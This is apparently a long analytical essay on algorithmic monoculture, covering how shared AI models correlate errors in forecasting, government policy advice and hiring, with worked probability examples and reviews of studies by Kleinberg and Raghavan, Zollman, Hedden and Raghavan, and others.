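Newer and larger models also make similar forecasts. Aitchison and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic used 113 Metaculus questions from 2025 to test four general models and one they had trained for forecasting. They compared the models' probabilities directly, so the outcomes could not inflate the similarity. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 gave similar forecasts, while xAI's Grok 4 and the model trained for forecasting differed more from the rest.

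They then tried every way to divide five forecasts among the models, with at most three from any one. The best combination had two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. On a scale where answering 50 per cent earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100, replacing Grok in this combination lowered the score by about 1.7 points, although Grok was only third in accuracy on its own. Replacing GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1 points, because the other could take its place.

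These differences are small, and the researchers chose the best team on the same 113 questions that they used to score it. They also collected the evidence in advance and put it into fixed prompts, which probably made the forecasts more alike than if each model had done its own research. Still, the ranking fits the theory that a model's value to a group depends on both its accuracy and how its errors differ from the others'. Similarly, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that discussion made groups of different models more accurate but did not help groups made up of copies of one model.

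### How good AI forecasters are now

People are more tempted to consult a shared adviser when it is better than they are, and AI forecasters have improved quickly. Metaculus runs tournaments in which bots, programs that forecast without human help, answer the same questions as professional forecasters before anyone knows the outcome. It then compares a team of the best bots with a team of professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in the summer. The last gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every individual bot.

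ForecastBench, a benchmark that continually adds new questions, also compares AI systems with human forecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with a long record of accurate forecasts. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

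The human sample in this comparison is small and old. In *ForecastBench* (2024), 39 superforecasters answered 20 questions each over nine days, with an average of eight answers per question. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems keep improving while the human results they are compared with date from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has an interest in the result, but the institute that runs *ForecastBench* also acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time.

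The market questions have a different weakness, because forecasters receive the current market price with each question. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The copier line* that by August, 442 of the forecasters on the benchmark had done worse than that price and none had clearly beaten it. A program that copied the price would therefore have outscored nearly all of them. The price is also a shared source of advice, so forecasters who stay close to it share its errors whichever AI model they use.

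*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August, bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, a live forecasting contest. De Neufville works with a company that makes such bots, but he also cautions that these tournaments are closer to exhibition matches than to strict comparisons. Taken together, the evidence makes it reasonable to treat the best AI forecasters as roughly equal to the best people on ordinary questions.

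### Who relies on which models

The AI forecasters are less independent than their names suggest. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, explains that such a system is usually a frontier model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that guides it through a long research process. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that 34 of the 39 bot makers who answered Metaculus's autumn 2025 survey used a frontier model. The most successful bots called a model about 28 times per question, and 86 per cent of the winners combined several forecasts. Differences in the bots' searches and prompts may make their errors somewhat less correlated, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

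Adding more bots does not help. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored 12 points below the professionals, while the ten best bots were almost level with them. Part of the reason is that the other bots were worse. But if the bots' errors had been independent, many would have cancelled out in a team that large.

Human forecasters use the same models. De Neufville writes that the top forecasters already use AI to find information and to supplement their own analysis. Recent tournaments therefore don't measure the human teams' unaided judgment alone, and a narrowing gap between people and bots could partly mean that people are using the same models. A record of which forecasters consulted which model, and when, would show whether their forecasts moved towards the model's.

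### Trials with an AI assistant

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 991 people answered six forecasting questions. Some could consult an assistant instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Others had one instructed to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened in the past. A control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts.

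Both frontier assistants made people between 24 and 28 per cent more accurate than the control group. Excluding one question that produced extreme results, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41 per cent and the deliberately flawed one by 29 per cent. The flawed assistant was therefore still useful, perhaps because people took facts and arguments from it and ignored its numbers, though the trial did not test that explanation.

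The researchers also tested whether the assistants reduced the variety of forecasts enough to harm the crowd's combined forecast, and found no consistent evidence that they did. The trial had only six questions, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The models were also much weaker than today's, and people may defer more to an adviser with a strong record.

A crowd's average forecast can get worse even when every member becomes more accurate. Suppose 100 people's errors each have variance σ² and correlate at 0.2, and AI help cuts each person's variance by a quarter but raises the correlation to 0.4. The variance of the average forecast's error then rises from 0.208σ² to 0.305σ², an increase of about 46%. The average forecast becomes more accurate only if the correlation stays below about 0.27.

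Sharing an adviser is less likely to make a crowd's average forecast worse if its members' errors are already highly correlated. If the correlation starts at 0.7, as the rough calculation above suggests for yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, the same improvement helps the crowd unless the correlation rises above 0.94. Researchers could measure the effect directly in future trials by reporting the accuracy of each group's average forecast alongside that of its members, on a few hundred questions instead of six.

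Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers it an open question whether AI forecasters' success extends to conditional questions, such as how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Only one of the two election results can occur, so the forecast for the other can't be checked against an outcome.

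## Policy advice from a few language models

Policy advice is as hard to check as a conditional forecast. It is also hard to find out how often officials ask a model for it. Governments publish a good deal about the AI tools they own, but much less about what their staff ask those tools.

### What officials use the models for

The United States keeps the most detailed public list of government uses of AI. According to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), the April 2026 inventory covers 3,611 uses at 56 federal agencies, with half of the uses already deployed or in trials. The article reports an increase of 105 per cent from 1,757 the previous year, but *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) gives an increase of 70 per cent, which implies an earlier total of about 2,100. An official audit, GAO's *Generative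 AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), found that all uses of AI at 11 agencies roughly doubled from 2023 to 2024, while uses of generative AI, which includes language models, rose about ninefold.

These counts are poor evidence about advice, because common entries include summarising text, recognising patterns and running chatbots, and one entry may stand for a single analyst or a whole department. They also don't show how concentrated the supply is. GovExec (2026) reports that Microsoft's products dominate the list of suppliers, with 102 uses of its Copilot assistant, and that agencies also often name Anthropic's Claude. But 102 is less than 3 per cent of the inventory, and Copilot can run on models from more than one developer, so readers can't tell from the product's name whose model was used.

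The most sensitive uses are the least documented. A photo caption in Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* cites Wall Street Journal reports that the Defense Department used Claude to help with the attack on Venezuela in which US forces captured President Nicolás Maduro. That help could have been anything from summarising intelligence to recommending a course of action.

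In *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, Thomas (2026) reports that a freedom of information request found that Britain's defence ministry keeps no central record of such use and leaves staff to verify what the tools produce. The ministry therefore has no central way to tell whether ten of its papers drew on the same model. In *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs*, Hosford (2026) reports that Irish departments said civil servants may use certain AI tools, but not to generate answers for members of parliament or journalists. *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a case closer to advice, in which an aide asked ChatGPT for comments on a draft speech by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham. The government said it had not used the suggestions.

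Araujo, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Governance and implementation of artificial intelligence in central banks*, surveyed central banks in 60 jurisdictions in late 2024 and found that 88 per cent already used generative AI, mostly to produce text and code. The banks expected it to affect research and statistics more than monetary policy. SEACEN's *Artificial Intelligence in Central Banking* (2026) found that 89 per cent of 19 institutions in Asia and the Pacific had adopted AI. But NDTV's *World's central banks are wary of AI, struggling to quit the dollar* reported another survey, in which more than 60 per cent of respondents said AI did not support their core operations. The surveys are compatible if most of these banks use AI for supporting work.

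Bullock, the governor of Australia's central bank, the RBA, says in *Technology and the Future of Central Banking at the RBA* that the bank does not use AI to formulate or set monetary policy, or any other policy. But the RBA's *AI Transparency Statement* lists analysis for the staff who advise decision makers among its uses of AI. That analysis can affect a decision without containing a recommendation. Suppose a model summarises 4,000 responses to a ministry's consultation and leaves out one good proposal. The minister never sees that proposal. If several ministries use the same model to summarise their consultations, they may miss the same kinds of proposals.

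How officials use a model also matters. Turobov and Coyle (2026), in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, analysed 63 United Nations texts with four methods. Officials' options range from pasting a document into a chat window to sending a whole archive through a commercial model. Turobov and Coyle found no technical criterion for choosing between the methods, although the choice shapes the evidence that a government acts on. Two ministries with the same model could reach different conclusions because they fed it their documents differently.

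### The tariff formula of April 2025

On 2 April 2025 President Donald Trump announced new tariffs on goods from across the world. Observers soon worked out where the rates came from. As Confino (2025), in *Trump’s tariff numbers appear to have been calculated*, explains, the calculation divided the US trade deficit with each country by that country's exports to the US. The administration then halved the result and applied a minimum of 10 per cent:

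tariff = the larger of 10% and ½ × (US deficit with the country / US imports from the country)

If a country sells the US goods worth $50 billion and buys $20 billion in return, the deficit is $30 billion, or 60 per cent of those sales, and the tariff is half that percentage, 30 per cent. According to Dawn, the White House objected to this account and published its own formula. The official version also divides by two constants, 4 and 0.25, but their product is 1, so they don't change the result. Confino (2025) reports in *Trump’s tariff formula used the wrong value in its calculations* that a conservative think tank argued that one of these values was wrong and had inflated the rates.

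Users of the social network X then noticed that chatbots suggested much the same formula. TMZ's *Theories Swirl White House Used A.I. to Calculate Newest Tariffs* (2025) reproduces a post that names GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 and Grok, which come from four companies. The Verge, a technology site, asked several chatbots similar questions and got answers that largely matched the White House's method. Fortune (2025) called the use of AI the "best guess so far" about the formula's origin.

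The tests show convergence between models, at least when people asked for something easy. They don't show that anyone in the White House asked a chatbot. The convergence was also partly due to the wording of the questions. One early prompt, which the forum contributor af78 copied, asked ChatGPT for "an easy way to calculate" tariffs that would level the trade deficit and told it to set a minimum of 10 per cent. The user had therefore supplied both the deficit and the minimum. Some of the tests took place after the formula was in the news, so a chatbot that searched the web could have found it there.

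The match is stronger evidence that an official used a chatbot if people rarely choose this formula on their own. Suppose we initially put the chance that an official used one at 20 per cent, and that chatbots give this formula nine times out of ten. The match raises that chance to only 27 per cent if an official working alone under the same instructions would choose the formula six times out of ten, but to 82 per cent if the official would choose it one time in twenty. Dividing a deficit by imports is an obvious way to turn it into a percentage, which favours the 27 per cent figure, but the tests had no human comparison group, such as trade officials and economics students given the same brief.

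If an official did ask, they had already made the main policy choice, to base tariffs on trade deficits, and wanted a quick method. Grok's answer, at least, included a warning that such a formula could provoke retaliation or raise costs for American consumers, but an official could copy the formula and leave out the warning.

### Seven models and 400 foreign-policy problems

Researchers can compare models' advice in experiments without having to guess who used it. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) uses 400 short scenarios, each with two or three possible responses. In one, a country has declared a border treaty void and must decide whether to accept the old border or send troops into the disputed area. Filling in different pairs of countries, such as China and Russia or the US and Mexico, produced 66,473 questions.

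The researchers tested seven models from 2024. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered every question five times on 13 December 2024, because their answers vary between runs. The other four were open models, which the researchers set to give their most probable answer every time.

| Type of problem | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | Use force or not, sometimes with a threat as a middle option | Significant differences; Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 8B chose force most, GPT-4o least |
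| Intervention | Commit resources abroad or stay out | No significant differences; every model favoured some intervention |
| Cooperation | Join, keep and enforce agreements or not | No significant differences; every model cooperated over 75 per cent of the time for each of five major powers |
| Alliances | Balance against a rising power, or one of three alternatives | No significant differences; balancing was the most common advice |

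Models from the same company can give different advice. Both Llama models come from Meta, but the smaller one chose force at a 26 per cent higher rate than the larger one. All the models recommended major interventions less often when the options included a middle course.

Similar averages are weaker evidence of convergence than they look. If two models each recommend force in 40 of 100 scenarios, they may pick the same 40 and agree every time, or pick entirely different ones and agree only in the 20 where neither recommends force. Jensen and colleagues compare the models' overall rates, but convergence depends on how often the models agree on the same scenario. Counting those agreements, and asking diplomats the same questions, would show whether asking several models is more like consulting one expert or several.

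The advice also depended on which country was asking. Models generally recommended less force and less intervention to China and Russia than to the US and Britain. When the only choice was force or no force, Gemini, Qwen2 and the small Llama model recommended force to the US and Britain more than half the time. None of the seven models did so for China, India or Russia. Two rival governments that consult the same model may therefore get different advice about the same dispute.

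All the questions were in English, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a Chinese official asking in Chinese would get the same answer as an American asking in English. The models are also several generations old, and choosing between two prepared answers is much simpler than having a conversation with an adviser.

Simulated crises, in which models respond to events over several rounds, are more realistic but have given mixed results. Jensen and colleagues cite one study in which models escalated unpredictably, even to nuclear weapons, and another in which AI did not necessarily lead to escalation. In a third, rewording a question without changing its meaning led to different recommendations. If current models are still this sensitive to wording, knowing which model a rival uses is not enough to predict the advice that model gives.

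### When rivals consult the same adviser

If two governments consult the same model and each knows it, whether that helps them depends on what they gain or lose by being predictable.

A shared adviser can steady a crisis if both sides want to avoid a fight and mainly fear that the other will strike first. For example, two states might each have to decide whether to mobilise their armies. The table gives invented values for the outcomes for one side, and the other side faces the same choice.

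| | Rival waits | Rival mobilises |
|---|---|---|
| We wait | 0 | −10 |
| We mobilise | −1 | −5 |

If the rival mobilises with probability p, the expected loss is 10p from waiting and 1 + 4p from mobilising, so waiting is better only if p is below one in six. If each side receives advice from the model to wait in 95 per cent of cases, and expects the other to follow its advice, both do better to wait. If the figure is only 75 per cent, a government that knows this does better to mobilise, whatever advice it receives. Both sides therefore have reason to wait only if the model reliably advises each of them to do so and each believes that the other will follow the advice.

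The 2024 models may not have met this condition. Three of them recommended force to the US and Britain in more than half of the two-choice problems, far above one in six. But that rate is an average over many disputes, and the advice in a particular crisis could be more consistent.

Predictability is harmful when one side gains by guessing what the other will do. Suppose a navy can send a convoy by either of two routes and an enemy can watch only one. If the navy chooses by tossing a coin, the enemy finds the convoy half the time. If the navy follows a model that recommends the northern route in 80 per cent of runs, an enemy with the same model can watch that route and find the convoy 80 per cent of the time. If both sides send convoys and rely on the model, each loses more ships than it would by tossing a coin. A model that recommended the coin toss would solve the problem, because the enemy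 could not predict the route from the advice.

Similarly, a rival in trade talks may learn how little it needs to concede by posing as the other delegation and asking the model for the lowest acceptable offer. This works only if the rival can reproduce the delegation's question well enough. A delegation is harder to imitate if it gives the model confidential information about its own economy, and even harder if it sometimes ignores the advice.

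The remaining danger is that delegations relying on the same model can miss the same idea, even when neither has to predict anything. Suppose both would prefer a settlement that nobody has thought of yet. If each has a 30 per cent chance of finding it independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7², or 51 per cent. If both instead rely entirely on one model with a 40 per cent chance of suggesting it, each is better advised than before, but the chance of a settlement falls to 40 per cent. The loss disappears if the model's chance exceeds 51 per cent, or if the delegations keep looking for ideas themselves or bring in a mediator who does. Using models from different companies would help less than it seems to, because evidence from forecasting and other tests shows that such models often make the same mistakes.

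There is no evidence from real negotiations. In the foreign-policy benchmark, a model advises one country at a time, and the other country cannot respond. The closest concern officials have raised, as Asia Times describes it, is that banks and asset managers with similar models will react to news in the same way and make a period of market stress worse. Those firms are numerous and respond to the same prices within minutes, whereas two governments have longer to notice that their advice is alike.

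Rivals may also have unequal access to the adviser. eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* reports on a House of Commons committee that examined US restrictions on the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The committee warned in July 2026 that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for such technology. A government that depends on a foreign model could lose it during a dispute with the country that controls it.

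### Governments had shared advisers before

Officials in different countries have long read the same textbooks, hired the same consultancies and met at the same conferences. Central banks share methods deliberately, and Araujo, Bruno and colleagues, in *Generative artificial intelligence in central banking*, recommend that they exchange best practices and invest jointly in software. American professional forecasters made strongly correlated errors for decades before they could ask a chatbot. The important question is therefore how much similarity the models add, and nobody seems to have measured that for policy advice. They could add some if officials use them for decisions that were never important enough to hire a consultant for, such as the wording of a minor regulation.

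A model can also give a government with few experts more options. A finance ministry with three economists may think of two ways to reform a fuel subsidy, while a model can list ten in a minute. If policy resembles the experiment in which ten scientific hypotheses from one model amounted to about three distinct ones, those ten reforms would amount to about three, which is still more than the ministry had. But if twenty small ministries all receive the same three, together they may explore fewer ideas than before.

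Governments can get more distinctive advice from a model by giving it their own records. The RBA is testing a chatbot that draws on nearly 20,000 of the bank's analytical documents from the past 40 years. Another central bank using the same underlying model with a different archive would get different answers, at least where the archives conflict. But the RBA's own staff could come to hold more similar views, because they would all consult the same summary of the bank's past thinking.

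Politicians then filter the advice they receive. Parties with opposing voters will reject different items from the same list, and a minister may ignore the whole list, as Downing Street says it did with the comments on the speech. Similar advice therefore may not lead to similar policies. But this filtering cannot restore a proposal that every adviser's model left out.

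## When a shared evaluator helps a group and when it harms it

Two delegations that rely on the same good model can miss a settlement that one of them might have found alone. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that a similar loss can occur among rational decision makers who know exactly how accurate the shared evaluator is. This can happen without an unexpected shock, and even when the evaluator is more accurate than the judgments it replaces.

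In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for every firm that uses it. The firms hire in random order. The first takes the top candidate on its list, and the second takes the highest remaining candidate on its own list.

### A better ranking that leaves both firms worse off

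Suppose the candidates are Ann, Ben and Cal, who would be worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. The firms don't know this and see only imperfect rankings. One standard model of such rankings, the Mallows model, makes the chance of a ranking proportional to

φ^(−d)

Here d is the number of pairs in the wrong order, and φ measures accuracy. Suppose each firm's own ranking has φ = 2, so each additional wrong pair halves a ranking's chance. The firm then has an 8/21 chance of getting the correct order and a 1/21 chance of getting the exact reverse. The algorithm, with φ = 2.2, puts Ann first 60.2 per cent of the time, compared with 57.1 per cent for a firm's own ranking. The table gives the expected value of the person a firm hires.

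| | Rival makes its own ranking | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm makes its own ranking | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.41 | 6.19 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both use it. Each then gets 6.19, but would have got 6.21 if both had made their own rankings.

This is because a second firm using the same list can't correct a mistake about Ann. If both firms use one list, neither hires her when the list puts her last, which happens 12.4 per cent of the time. With separate lists, the firm that hires second judges her independently, and she goes unhired only 11.6 per cent of the time. The algorithm reduces the risk of losing Ben, but not by enough to make up for losing Ann more often.

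The loss here is only about 0.2 per cent, and it occurs only when the algorithm is slightly better than the firms' own rankings. With these values, both firms use the algorithm and end up worse off only if it puts Ann first between 59.3 and 60.5 per cent of the time. Below that range, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does better with its own ranking, and above it, both firms gain from sharing the algorithm. In an example with three candidates and normally distributed errors, Kleinberg and Raghavan found a loss of about 4 per cent.

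Their theorem says that, however accurate the firms' own rankings are, some more accurate algorithm will produce this trap if two conditions hold:

- **A fresh look helps.** When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice on either list must still be better, on average, than the second choice on the same list. A committee that has just hired its favourite would then do better to meet again and rank the remaining candidates afresh than to take the next name on its list.
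- **A weaker rival helps.** The firm that hires second must do better when the other firm's ranking is less accurate, because good candidates are then more likely to be left.

The Mallows model always meets both conditions, but other models of error do not. Under the Plackett–Luce model, an independent ranking helps the second firm exactly as much as the shared one, so firms should use the most accurate ranking. With 15 candidates and more frequent extreme errors, the shared ranking can even be better than an equally accurate independent one.

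Later work suggests that the damage is usually limited when firms can choose. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on the loss in a hiring market with advice and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that market. Hedden and Raghavan describe a related result that guarantees at least half of the best possible total value. The intuition is that a firm with much to gain from independent information will get it. But this protects the group only if the firm that pays for the information also benefits from it.

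The hiring model also assumes that only one firm can hire Ann. Advice is different because any number of players can choose the Berlin Defence and any number of governments can copy a tax. Sharing an evaluator can still harm them, but the harm comes from making the same errors and leaving the same options untried.

### Three objections to monoculture

Raghavan, who helped prove the original theorem, and Hedden have since considered three objections to monoculture and concluded that it is less of a problem than its critics think.

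One objection to a shared algorithm is that a person it rates badly will be turned away everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan answer that the number of jobs stays the same, and that once one firm has hired its favourite, the next firm hires the runner-up. Suppose three people compete for two jobs and nothing is known about the rankings. Each person misses out under 2 of the 6 possible shared rankings and under 12 of the 36 possible pairs of separate rankings, so the risk is one in three either way. Hedden and Raghavan find the objection unconvincing even when the worry is about a whole social group.

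Their answer is weaker if the evaluators agree more about some groups than about others. Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski (2022), in *Correlation of rankings in matching markets*, studied college admissions in which one group's scores are more alike from college to college than another's. When one group's scores become more alike, more students in every group get their first choice. But more students in that group get no place, even if each college ranks the groups fairly, because a student who just misses one college will probably miss the others too.

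The objection about agency has two opposite versions. People may have too little control over their prospects if they cannot learn from one rejection and do better elsewhere, or too much if they can raise their score by gaming a single test. Hedden and Raghavan think these considerations favour neither system overall. Applying to many firms with different tests mostly helps people with time and money. A single score encourages gaming, but a score averaged over many tests rewards real improvement, which raises results on all of them.

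They take the third objection, about information, more seriously. In one of their simulations, firms chose among 1,000 candidates. Firms that each made an independent estimate of every candidate hired better people than firms that all used one equally accurate estimate. But the firms did best when they all shared the average of the independent estimates. So the harm came from relying on a single estimate, not from all the firms acting on the same information.

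This is a strong argument for pooling judgments, but it requires independent judgments. Hedden and Raghavan concede that collecting them may be impractical, since asking every hiring manager about every candidate would defeat the purpose of an algorithm. Averaging the answers of several frontier models is easy, but it helps less if the models make the same mistakes.

### How much agreement is too much

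To tell whether the models make the same mistakes unusually often, we need to know how often independent models would do so. Suppose two models each answer 70 per cent of questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 49 per cent of questions and both wrong on 9 per cent, so they would agree on 58 per cent.

Now suppose that half of the questions are easy and half are hard. Each model is right on 95 per cent of the easy questions and 45 per cent of the hard ones, so its overall accuracy is still 70 per cent. Even if the models answer independently within each half, they are both right or both wrong on 70.5 per cent of questions, compared with 58 per cent if all the questions were equally difficult. An analyst who ignores difficulty would mistake the additional 12.5 points for a sign of monoculture.

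In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) used data from the two leaderboards on which Kim and colleagues had found that models often choose the same wrong answer. When they used a baseline that accounted for the difficulty of each question and answer option, much of the apparent correlation disappeared, and some turned slightly negative.

This does not prove that the models are independent, because nobody knows a question's difficulty in advance, and the analyst has to infer it from how many models get the question wrong. If all the models come from one company and share a blind spot, the questions in it look hard, so monoculture is hardest to detect when every available model belongs to it. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, the measured correlation between them was little more than noise. It rose as they added models from other companies, which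 correctly answered some of the questions that OpenAI's models had all missed.

Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. They advise analysts to justify their baseline with theory, include varied models and report whether the result holds under other reasonable baselines. On the larger leaderboard, they did find some monoculture that question difficulty and subject could not explain. The models there fell into two clusters, apparently according to who had built them.

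For someone choosing an adviser, who else makes a shared mistake matters more than its cause. If two models fail on a question because it is hard for everybody, asking a person will not help, but a person may know the answer if the question is hard only for models. Comparing models only with each other cannot distinguish these cases, which is why many of the studies of science, forecasting and policy need a human comparison.

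### Settling on the worse theory

Averaging can improve estimates of options that somebody has tried, but it cannot produce results for untried ones. Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, used computer simulations to show how a community can stop testing the better option because its members share their results too widely.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains the model with two drugs. Doctors know that the old drug works half the time. The new one works 50.1 per cent of the time, but the doctors know only that it is slightly better or slightly worse than the old one. In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients whichever drug she believes is better. She then updates her belief using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with.

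The doctors learn only from trials of the new drug. If a run of bad luck convinces them all that it is worse, they stop using it and get no further results that could correct the mistake. One bad run can convince the whole group at once if every doctor sees all the results. If the doctors are instead arranged in a ring and each hears from only two neighbours, some don't hear the bad news and keep testing, so the group takes longer to agree but is more often right.

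The advantage of sharing less requires a hard problem, few researchers and little data in each round. Rosenstock and colleagues repeated the simulations with other numbers. With ten doctors, the ring's advantage was less than two percentage points when the new drug worked 51 per cent of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5 per cent. With 100 doctors and the original success rates, the ring always found the better drug, and the fully connected group found it 99.12 per cent of the time. But the ring needed 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected group.

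They also point out better remedies than hiding results. A community can share all its data with everyone and still require more evidence before it drops a theory, or include some stubborn members who keep testing an unpopular one.

The usual historical example is the bacterial theory of stomach ulcers, which researchers abandoned in the mid-twentieth century and which later proved largely correct. Zollman blamed its abandonment on the wide acceptance of one large study, published by the gastroenterologist Palmer in 1954. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the History of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, object that such accounts rarely consider the state of research before Palmer. If the theory was already losing support, the case is much weaker evidence that fast communication caused researchers to abandon it.

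A language model trained on the whole literature resembles the fully connected group, since everyone who consults it draws on the same evidence. It also gives them all the same interpretation of that evidence, and the doctors in the simulation could go wrong even without a shared interpretation. Hedden and Raghavan tested a version closer to this situation, in which people arrived one after another and chose whichever of two options had the better record so far. They either all saw one shared record or were split into groups with separate records. The more groups there were, the more often society's combined data identified the better option. Hedden and Raghavan proved that, over a long enough period, a single shared record is always more likely to fail.

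They consider this perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture, but the failure is less likely if some people try the neglected option anyway, because they ignore the advice, have unusual needs or enjoy taking risks. Hiring also forces some exploration, because firms cannot all employ the same person. Laboratories, however, can all study the same family of battery materials, so the theorem applies to research more directly than to hiring, the subject of most of the debate.

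### Diverse groups and the best individuals

A 2004 theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page seems to support diversity more generally. Under the theorem's conditions, a group of randomly chosen problem solvers will outperform a group of the best individuals.

For example, suppose there are three kinds of solver and 100 problems. The best kind solves 70 of them and the others solve 50 and 40, but together the three kinds can solve all 100. Ten solvers of the best kind still solve only 70, because they all fail on the same 30. Ten solvers drawn at random, with each kind equally likely, will include all three kinds about 95 per cent of the time, and can then solve every problem.

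The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem needed an extra condition to be true, and that the corrected version is trivial. Its conclusion follows almost at once from the assumptions that somebody can always improve on an imperfect solution and that the pool of people is large enough for the best individuals to be copies of one another. She also objected to using the theorem as mathematical proof that diversity is better than ability in real organisations. Human experts are not copies of one another, and a group of varied experts could beat both groups in the example.

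The theorem is also about different ways of searching for a solution. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a review of this research, Zollman (2025) notes that these differences are related to demographic diversity in complicated ways. Zollman adds that using different approaches has little value on easy problems, where small improvements lead everyone to the best answer. It helps when many solutions look good but cannot be improved by small steps, and several laboratory experiments with people suggest the same.

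Thompson's objection is less damaging when the solvers are AI models, because ten calls to the best model do consult ten copies of it. But a random mix of models may not do much better, since ten hypotheses from ten different models amounted to less than one more idea than ten from a single model. The theorem also assumes that the group recognises a better solution when someone proposes one. A proof checker can do this for mathematicians, but nothing comparable exists for a ministry choosing between housing policies.

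### When being different pays

People who share an evaluator could avoid some of these losses by deliberately choosing differently. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models are as good at this as people. They asked 301 people and 16 models to name things such as a city, a colour or a month. Some only had to give a valid answer, while others were told they would be rewarded for matching an unseen partner or for differing from one. The table shows how often two answers agreed, averaged over 12 questions.

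| Instruction | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 9% |

Agreement between copies of a model fell by more than half when differing was rewarded, but the models still agreed far more often than people did. The agreement rate is essentially the concentration index, so a rate of 27 per cent corresponds to fewer than four equally common answers, and a rate of 4 per cent to 25.

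The models often seemed to understand the task, since their written reasoning discussed the need for an obscure answer. But two copies that reason alike can pick the same one. The surest way to differ is to choose at random, in which case two choices match one time in twelve for months and one time in 26 for letters. Telling the models to list many answers and then pick one at random reduced agreement, as did a setting that makes their output more variable, but people were still better at giving different answers.

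The models varied widely around these averages. When they were supposed to differ, copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed 11 per cent of the time and copies of Gemma 3 agreed 93 per cent. Models that reason before answering did better, and all 16 are at least a year old, so current models may have narrowed the gap. Naming a city is also far simpler than choosing a research topic. Still, telling models to be original is unlikely to make the advice two users receive differ as much as two people's own ideas would.

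In markets, prices and shortages can lead people who start with the same choice to choose differently. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated 50 shippers who used language models to choose among 20 freight carriers. On the first day, up to 76 per cent of requests went to the same carrier. That carrier soon filled up and raised its price, and over the following month the shippers spread out and tried new carriers. Splitting the shippers among models from three companies had no clear effect, but showing each carrier's remaining capacity reduced concentration by a third.

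An idea does not run out of room or rise in price when many people choose it. A scientist who tests an unpopular theory does the work, while everyone benefits from the result. As Zollman notes, people may therefore explore too little even when they know the group needs more exploration. Credit for being first only partly compensates the scientist for this work.

### Comparing the cases

Four features help to explain why sharing an evaluator does more harm in some fields than in others.

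| Field | Can people check the answer? | Does being different pay? | Do users share errors? | Do people test neglected options? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament chess | Each game gives a result within hours | Yes, if the surprise costs little | Yes, where the engine is wrong | Often |
| Correspondence chess | Slowly, and nearly every result is a draw | Rarely | Yes, and the opponent may miss the same win | In analysis, but it seldom changes the result |
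| Go | Each game gives a result within hours | Sometimes, but corner patterns still converged | Yes, including a flaw common to several programs | Sometimes, but players missed that flaw for years |
| Scientific research | Proofs and experiments yes, choice of topic hardly | Yes, but late and uncertainly | Models' ideas overlap, effect on scientists unknown | Only if someone pays for the work |
| Forecasting | Yes, except for conditions that never occur | Little for the individual, more for the crowd | Yes, but people's errors correlate too | Not needed, since events happen anyway |
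| Policy advice | Rarely | Depends on whether rivals gain by predicting each other | Probably, but nobody has measured it | Seldom |

Sharing an evaluator is safest when people can check its answer independently, as they can with a computer-checked proof. It is also useful when people mainly need to agree, as when two drivers must choose the same side of the road. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, the models were much better than people at matching a partner.

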